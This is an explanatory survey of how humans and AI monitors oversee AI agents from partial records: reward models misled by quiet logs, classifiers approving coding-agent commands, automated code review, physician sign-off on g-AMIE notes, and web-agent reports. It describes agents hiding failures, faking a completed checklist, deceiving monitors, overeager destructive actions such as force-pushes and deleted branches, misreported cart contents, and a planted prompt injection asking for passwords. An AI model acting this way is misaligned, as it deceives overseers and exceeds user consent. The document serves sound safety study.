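In one example, an evaluator rates several pieces of code and misses the only security hole. Since the evaluator never believes a hole is present, the ratings contain no information about how bad holes are, and a learner could even conclude that the evaluator likes them. Adding one piece of code with a hole that the evaluator notices solves the problem. If valid code gets 2 points and valid code with a noticed hole gets −6, a hole must lower the rating by 8 points. The learner can then give a lower rating to the code with the missed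 hole, if it can recognize holes itself and knows that the evaluator missed this one.

Evaluators can therefore misjudge many cases and still provide enough information, as long as they sometimes recognize each kind of problem. Developers don't need to know exactly which features an evaluator uses, either. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model is enough if it can represent everything the evaluator might believe and value, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity within that model.

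They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model. When the log only leaves facts out, this requires a small change to ordinary RLHF: the reward model is given only what the evaluator saw while it learns from the evaluator's feedback, and is given the full run when it later scores the agent. A reward model that had learned from logs that installation errors are bad could then penalize an error that the agent had discarded. Lang and Forré did not test the proposal, and it is more speculative for evaluators who lack skill, because the model then has to reproduce their blind spots.

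### Adding a few fully informed labels

Another option is to combine many cheap judgments based on logs with a few expensive ones based on full runs. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a similar trade-off by training language models to classify text. A correct label cost one unit, and a weak label, produced by a much smaller model, cost a tenth of a unit. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of up to 64 units, while buying only correct ones worked best with 1,024 or more. Between those budgets, a mixture worked best. At 257 units, the best mixture had about nine weak labels for every correct one.

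These numbers may not apply to logs. The weak labels were wrong because a small model lacked skill, and some of its mistakes probably cancelled out. Evaluators who misread a quiet log are likely to make the same mistake each time, and an agent in training will learn to produce more logs of that kind.

Full inspections can also correct the evaluator's beliefs. An agent that has learned to hide CUDA failures always attempts the installation, so every quiet log it leaves hides a failure. An evaluator who inspects a few of them will become suspicious enough that hiding failures no longer benefits the agent. In the NumPy example, inspections only replace one problem with another. If the agent has learned to stop after Python, the evaluator discovers that quiet logs mean NumPy is missing and stops trusting them, so the agent switches to long logs. The evaluator then has no quiet logs to inspect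 and can't learn to trust them again.

### Trained models that look better than they are

In an early case of this problem, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré recount that evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In a 2024 experiment, a language model changed a file that a simulated evaluator didn't see, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete. In another 2024 study, models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check answers and programs properly.

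Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, report that several kinds of deception emerged in small language models trained as agents for role-playing, answering questions by searching, and online shopping. They attribute this to rewards based mainly on final outcomes, with no check on the intermediate steps. To counter it, they train a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's full run and point out deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each accusation against the record. If the record supports the accusation, the monitor gets a reward and the agent gets a penalty.

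This works in theory if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains from deception. In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, hiding errors looks 1 point better than showing them, and half the attempts fail. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 2 points for each one makes hiding errors worse for the agent than showing them. The verifier is meant to give the monitor c points for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly finding none and −c for anything else, so a correct report should score at least c more than an incorrect one. If the verifier makes mistakes, a correct report will still score more on average as long as the verifier's average error on any report is less than c/2.

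Li and colleagues report a 26.0% improvement in reducing deception in role-playing, compared with the strongest alternatives they tested. Success without deception improved by 15.3% on the search task and 39.8% on the shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. However, the monitor can detect only what the record contains.

Even a complete record may not be enough if the feedback comes too early. *RLHS* (2025) deals with users who fail to predict how an AI's answer will affect them later. Someone who asks an AI which laptop to buy may rate the advice highly before discovering that the laptop can't run the software they need. The evaluator would have to wait for the outcome, or predict it, before giving a rating.

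## Approving a coding agent's commands without seeing what it read

An overseer who must approve a command before it runs can't judge it by its outcome. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a project's files, edit them and run commands that can delete data or publish a password within seconds. For a long time, Claude Code asked its user before most of these steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic warns of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to requests because they face so many.

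In 2026 both companies released a second AI model that approves or blocks commands in the user's place, but they chose to show it different things.

### What auto mode's classifier sees

Anthropic's version is called *auto mode*. The overseer is a language model used as a classifier, which sorts each proposed action into "allow" or "block". Anthropic had logged incidents among its own staff. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared store of code. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Each agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Anthropic calls this *overeager* behaviour.

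Most actions never reach the classifier, because auto mode sorts them into three tiers:

1. Tools that only read or search run freely, and so does anything that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any program run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run freely, because version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files, lets the user review and undo them.
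3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Auto mode removes the agent's prose so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes everything the agent read, such as files, web pages and command output. This material may contain a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker has planted to redirect an AI model. A separate program scans the material and warns the agent about suspicious passages. Some other designs make the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted, but auto mode lets the agent change its plan afterward.

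The classifier can often judge a command without seeing what the agent read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside website for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. Even without the file, the classifier can detect that the agent is about to send passwords to an outside website and that the user never asked for this, so it should block the action whatever prompted it.

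The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the material the agent had read. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the decision. When the classifier saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. It needs the user's messages too, because an action such as deleting a folder can be right or wrong depending on the request.

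### A fast filter and a slower check

In the first stage, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model looks at the same material again in a second stage and reasons step by step before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

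| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone would stop about nine of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with about 850 harmless ones. The two stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would therefore prevent about 800 mistaken blocks but let through about one more dangerous action.

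A mistaken block is also less disruptive than it was when a person had to step in. The classifier's refusal goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. Auto mode escalates to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The 17% rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully.

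### How far the user's consent reaches

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to shared code. The agent then decides to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy. The classifier identifies that a force-push can destroy work, but treats the cleanup request as permission.

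Two users can type the same request and want different things. One would be happy with a force-push, while the other has a colleague's unfinished work on the branch. If both sessions contain the same messages and commands, no classifier can tell these users apart. Auto mode therefore treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The classifier can then check the messages for whether the user named the action, instead of guessing what the user would want.

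Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user's permission must name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch, and normally covers only one action. This rule will block some actions the user would have welcomed, and the user then has to ask for them explicitly. Some unauthorized actions still get through because the classifier sometimes accepts a message that merely resembles approval. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

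The record of what a user has agreed to can also be lost during a long session. Claude Code condenses earlier messages to save space, which may remove a user's instruction not to publish anything yet. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a fixed rule, which applies before the classifier is involved.

When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the second agent's session. A classifier that saw only that session would see every task as if the user had requested it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the record still shows whether the user or the first agent came up with it.

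### When the source of a value is hidden

Removing everything the agent read also removes evidence of where its information came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent lists the cluster's jobs, picks the one with the most similar name and tries to cancel it using its ID, abc123. The classifier sees the ID but not the list, so it can't tell whose job it is or whether the agent made up the ID.

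Under the convention about consent, the classifier should block the action because the user never named job abc123. This is the safe choice, but the classifier would also block an agent that had looked up the right job. Anthropic accepts such mistaken blocks to keep planted instructions away from the classifier.

A company can give the classifier some of the missing information by having its own software attach a note, which the classifier will read, to the result of an agent's action. In the example, the note could state who owns job abc123, so the classifier would have the fact it needs without reading the rest of the cluster's output.

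### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares people with the classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

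The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers had the information they needed, because the dangerous command was on their screens. They failed in the same way as the programmers in an earlier example who missed defects in code they could have read. The result may exaggerate how careless people are in their own work, since the testers had no project at risk. Commands whose danger is clear from the text are also well suited to a classifier that reads commands. And Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default for most subscribers.

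Figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion but have their own weaknesses. By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests but rejecting 39% of Claude's plans, so they evidently do object when they are reading something that seems worth reading. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

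### Adding a few selected facts

In the same article, Anthropic describes giving the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings. Claude Code now runs git status, which lists changes not yet committed to the version history, before a command that could discard them. A reset command is harmless if there are no such changes, but otherwise it can destroy a day's programming. Claude Code runs the check itself, so the classifier doesn't depend on the agent's account.

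The classifier also gets information on whether the destination of uploaded code is public, private or on the user's list of trusted places. An upload that may be routine when it goes to the team's private store would be a leak if it went to a public one. This information helps the classifier in the same way that the hold marker helped the overseer in the file-deletion example.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after these changes by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared only some of the attacks with Anthropic. Among the rest, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. But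 Anthropic added new rules about handling data at the same time, so we can't tell from this test how much the extra facts contributed. The attacks were also designed to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

Users can also tell the classifier in advance which websites, storage and code repositories their organization trusts, describing them as they would to a new engineer. The classifier reads the project's standing instructions too.

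Sometimes a clearer command can give the classifier the information it needs without more context. For example, auto mode by default blocks a command to delete a whole folder if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value the classifier can't see. The agent can then write out the folder's actual location and try again.

### Watching what a command does

Some commands can't be judged from their text, however clearly the agent writes them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it removes the source code as well.

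Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that judges an agent's command by its effects. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off and records what happens. A language model then reads a short report of the effects, such as which files changed, and decides whether they fit the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason. On one set of tasks, the typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record of the command's activity.

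The test used 102 tasks in which a program did something harmful that its name didn't suggest. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The table shows how often the dangerous tasks ended in harm and how often the approver wrongly blocked a twin.

| What the approver read | Harm, no report | Twins blocked, no report | Harm, with report | Twins blocked, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
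| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Seeing the full dialogue without the report made the approver more suspicious but no better at telling a dangerous task from its twin. An approver that had the report made almost no mistakes, even when it knew nothing about the request. The harm in these tasks was a deleted or overwritten file, which is easy to recognize from the effects alone. An approver would need the user's request more often in work where deleting the same file could be right or wrong.

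Having a model predict the effects was much less useful than observing them. With predicted effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Apparently the predictions left too much uncertainty about what the program would do, so the approver tended to block both versions.

Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code with Caper. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the same tasks, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a second, more varied set of 682 tasks. These figures give an independent comparison of two views with everything else held equal. They don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models.

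Caper can undo only changes to the workspace, so it switches the network off during the trial. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs.

### Auto-review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, *Auto-review*, relies more on a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which an agent can do only limited damage. Inside it, Codex can read files, edit those in a given folder and run local programs without approval. It has to ask before doing anything beyond these limits, such as connecting to a website, and a second Codex agent reviews the request.

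Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

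The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* sees more than auto mode's classifier does. It sees the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant actions with their output, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. In the example of the cancelled job, the reviewer could check whether job abc123 appeared in the cluster's list. But it is also exposed to the agent's account of events and to whatever text the agent came across.

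In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. It also blocked 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions in three categories, including leaking secrets. When Trębacz and colleagues added more categories, such as destroying data, it blocked 90.2%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it considered them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. On a third test, the reviewer caught 96.1% of harmful runs, where a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it.

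The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that it seldom blocks requests that users want to allow, but weaker evidence of good judgment, because people who approve nearly everything will also have approved some requests they should have refused.

OpenAI's 90.3% and the 83% of overeager actions that auto mode caught don't show which company chose the better view for its reviewer, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic real ones, and the two reviewers run on different models. Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to redirect each agent with planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This doesn't show which view is better either, because the latest Claude models resisted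 almost all of these attacks even without auto mode, with an average success rate of 0.09%, which left few for auto mode to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with no reviewer, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review seems to have stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. The rest of the gap between the companies comes from the agents, not the reviewers.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer judges only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so it never sees harm done inside. They also report that testers could sometimes mislead it into approving a command. OpenAI does not offer it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request that looks harmless.

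Nobody had to judge the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox one by one, because its designers had decided in advance that the possible harm was small enough to accept. OpenAI advises users who face too many reviews of routine actions to adjust the sandbox's boundary, for example by adding a scratch folder that the agent may write to, before they loosen the reviewer's rules.

### Reviewing code needs the whole repository

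Neither approval system checks whether the agent's code works. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder, and Auto-review ignores those edits if they stay inside the sandbox. Both leave that check to code review, in which someone reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the shared code. OpenAI released an automated code reviewer in 2025.

Earlier automated reviewers mostly received only the *diff*, the lines that a change adds and removes, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a reviewer that could search the whole repository and run the code. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the repository and could run code. Special training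 improved the results further.

Every line of a change can be correct and the change can still break code outside the diff. Suppose a change makes a function return a price in cents instead of dollars. If another part of the program calls that function and still expects dollars, customers will see a price 100 times too high, and nothing in the diff reveals this. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), another automated reviewer, has tools to look up what a human reviewer would check in such a case: the whole of the changed function, definitions and tests elsewhere, the places that call the function, and other changes made at the same time.

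An overseer can often tell with little information whether an action is permitted, because permission depends on what the user asked for and a few facts about what the action affects. The overseer doesn't need to understand a company's software to know that an agent asked to fix a spelling mistake should not delete the customer database. Judging whether code is correct usually requires far more information, because correctness depends on everything that interacts with the code. Both generalizations have exceptions. An overseer can't judge a command that clears out build files without knowing what it will delete, and anyone can see from the diff that a password written into the code is a mistake.

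Even a reviewer who can see the whole repository lacks some context. Trębacz (2025) says in a talk that the reviewer often doesn't know the developer's intentions or the full environment in which the code will run, and has to make informed guesses. For example, if the developer meant to switch to cents and will update the other functions tomorrow, a warning about them may be unnecessary.

OpenAI therefore has the reviewer comment only when a comment is likely to be worth the reader's time. The expected value of a comment is

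P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a reviewer's comment has a 70% chance of being right, would save 100 minutes of later repairs and takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. On average, the comment saves 70 − 10 − 6 = 54 minutes. If the problem would take only 5 minutes to repair later, the comment loses 12.5 minutes on average, and the reviewer should not make it. The reviewer will miss some real problems this way, but OpenAI expects developers to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms.

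The reviewer's accuracy is hard to measure. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade its comments, but Trębacz says they found it difficult to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. She once thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and it took her an hour to find out that it was right. Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That suggests the comments are often useful, though a developer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. The figure also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

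Developers who review an agent's code carefully may be no more careful about approving its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much each group used agents. Only 20% of the developers kept or checked a log of what their agents did. The results are self-reported, but the survey is independent of the companies that sell the agents.

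Automated review may also make people less attentive to code. Trębacz reports that some developers had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to release. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it may miss the same mistake in both roles. Developers made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on people's code. Trębacz and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on the model's own work, but they acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ in other ways and that they can't measure this directly.

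## Signing off from a summary the AI wrote

Auto mode hides a coding agent's prose from its classifier. Many other overseers rely on such prose because a long task produces more material than anyone wants to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. The AI that did the work can summarize such a log in seconds, but then it also decides what the overseer sees.

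### A physician approves an AI's notes

In many countries, only a licensed professional may give a patient a diagnosis or treatment plan. Google designed g-AMIE, a version of its experimental medical chatbot AMIE, to work within this rule. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that g-AMIE interviews patients by text but may not give them individual advice. The chatbot takes a medical history, asks further questions to choose between possible diagnoses, and repeats the main points so that the patient can correct them. A second AI component checks all replies for medical advice and rewrites any that contain it.

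After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note in a standard medical format, with sections for the patient's account, measurements and test results, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. Later, a physician views the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

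Vedadi and colleagues tested this with 60 invented cases. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who in the US often work under a physician's supervision. Like g-AMIE, these clinicians had to avoid giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews. Other physicians then graded the results.

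| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Correct condition ranked first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a clinician's case, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. In interviews, the reviewers said editing the notes was mentally demanding.

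The table probably understates what the clinicians can do. They had no training in interviewing by text without giving advice, which is an unusual way for a doctor to work. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to compare ability in ordinary practice.

### What the reviewing physicians missed

Graders judged that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. Edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so the reviewers had less room to improve them.

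The graders agreed with the reviewer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43% they thought the reviewer should have edited the message differently, and in 7% that there was too little information to send one. Some of this disagreement is normal among doctors, and these doctors also had no shared clinic in mind when they judged which tests or referrals were practical. Still, the study gives little reason to think a physician's approval made the diagnosis more accurate.

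The reviewers were better at correcting false statements in the notes. g-AMIE invented or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 21% for the early-career physicians and 14.3% for the other clinicians. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the patient's upper right abdomen, so it rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have found this reasoning sensible. But Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers, who also had the transcript, consistently corrected invented details.

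A transcript can't show how the patient would have answered a question that nobody asked. Suppose neither the note nor the transcript mentions chest pain. The patient may have none, or may have had it for a week without thinking it relevant. The documents would be the same in either case, but only in the second would the patient need urgent care. An experienced reviewer might notice that chest pain was never discussed and ask for a follow-up. A reviewer who doesn't notice will approve the note because everything in it is true.

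The format of the note reveals some gaps. If the interview produced no information about allergies, g-AMIE has to write "N/A" under that heading, so the reviewer can see that nobody has established whether the patient has any. But all the symptoms of the current illness share one section, so a missing question about chest pain leaves no blank. The graders had a list of ten warning signs for each case, while the reviewers had to think of them unaided. A good clinician would not ask about all ten, but the list would have helped the reviewers decide whether a gap mattered.

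Nobody could examine the patients, since the interviews took place by text. Several reviewers wanted to call patients, order tests or send people to hospital directly, but could not do so from the screen. Some also said they would always want to verify certain symptoms and physical findings themselves.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in Utah in which physicians gradually stop approving an AI's prescriptions in advance. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes how the company's app photographs a patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score. The app handles mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a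 short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

Physicians approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. If they found no errors in the first 100, they could be 95% confident that the AI gets fewer than about 3% wrong, provided later patients resemble the first ones. After 500 without an error, the limit would fall to about 0.6%.

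These figures also depend on the physician being able to recognize a bad prescription from the material on the screen. Doctors usually avoid prescribing some acne creams during pregnancy. If the app didn't ask about pregnancy and the physician saw only what the app had collected, the physician could miss the problem in all 500 reviews. The photographs are more useful than the severity score, because a physician can look at a face and disagree with the AI's assessment.

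The short list limits the harm that can result when the AI and the reviewer lack the same facts, much as a sandbox limits what a coding agent can damage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also leaves Nolla with a reason to look for errors, because the company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm that its AI causes.

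An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). A long run of easy renewals in one class therefore doesn't count as evidence about another. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Renewals also require less of the AI, because a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug.

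### Three items in the log, two in the cart

People who check web agents' work have the same difficulty, with less at stake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants supervised or checked Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its standard screen lists the agent's steps, with summaries, next to the browser and a series of screenshots.

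In the first study, participants used this screen to run three tasks at once. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

The restaurant prepares what is in the cart, even if the log differs. An agent can write "added three items" whether all three clicks worked or the website ignored one. A report is therefore weaker evidence than the state it describes, because errors can occur in the reporting as well as in the state itself. The participant could have checked the cart in the browser on the same screen. A designer could also have ordinary software automatically read the cart and display its contents beside the user's request.

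The other tasks went worse. Participants and the agent together got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Washington State residents pay a different price, but only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state. In a third task, collecting tuna appetizers from a recipe site, 5 of 10 attempts ended in a wrong list, usually because the agent had not scrolled far enough. Even if every recipe on such a list is correct, a reader can't tell from the list that others are missing.

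Sometimes the overseer needs to check how the agent reached the final state as well as the state itself. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic test, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Passi and Singh advise against asking an agent to explain its steps afterwards instead of reviewing them, since these explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

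### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes. The *citation* display explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. The *specification* display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants saw finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the full log.

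| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so some of these differences may be due to the tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the flowchart's poor result. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the misreading. Some participants couldn't connect the separate items in the specification display to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full log more often with this display than with the others.

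### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

The third study tested a display that combined the checklist and the assumptions with the full log. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. The display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

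Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the original. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two more right answers with the original.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance. Averaged over all answers, the new display saved about 12 seconds per answer. However, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the original.

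The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's own log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A user who looked only at the tick could mistake the agent's claim for the result of a check. Participants who looked further often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. One said he could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

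False confidence matters if it stops people from taking a second look. Suppose a company's staff check 1,000 answers and half are wrong, as in the study. At the study's rates, they would miss about 230 wrong answers with either display, and the new one would save them a little over three hours. If their extra confidence kept them from catching just five of those 230 on a second look, the new display would be worth using only if each error took less than about 40 minutes to fix. A wrong museum price might take less than that, but a wrong payment probably wouldn't. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, checking them all would take almost an hour longer with the new display, because people in the study checked wrong answers faster with it but took about seven seconds longer on each right one.

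The study may also understate the difference between the two displays. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which they said they would not bother to do in everyday life. A display could help or mislead someone more if they relied on it alone.

### When a summary is enough

The AI could write the same summary whether it did the job properly or forgot something, guessed or wrote something false. To make the summary sufficient for judging the AI's actions, a designer has to control what it must contain and where its facts come from.

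An overseer can spot omissions in a summary when someone other than the AI decides in advance what it has to cover. A medical note could have a line for each important warning sign, where the AI must enter the patient's answer or "not asked". A web agent's report could have a line for each price the calculation needs, marked "found" or "estimated". Participants in the Microsoft studies asked for something similar, and one ranked the specification display first because it showed what the agent could not find. A preset list reveals only the omissions that its designer foresaw. For an open-ended search, such as finding every tuna appetizer on a site, the overseer needs a count from another source to compare with the agent's list.

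Each claim in a summary also needs a link to a record that the AI did not write, such as the patient's typed answers or the restaurant's cart page. A link to the agent's own log only shows that the agent made the same claim twice. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, as it did in the debates about hidden stories, but a summary has no opposing debater to point out what the quotation leaves out. The overseer must then follow some of the links. If one claim in ten has no support, following ten links at random will expose at least one such claim about 65% of the time. Following only the most interesting-looking link could miss them all.

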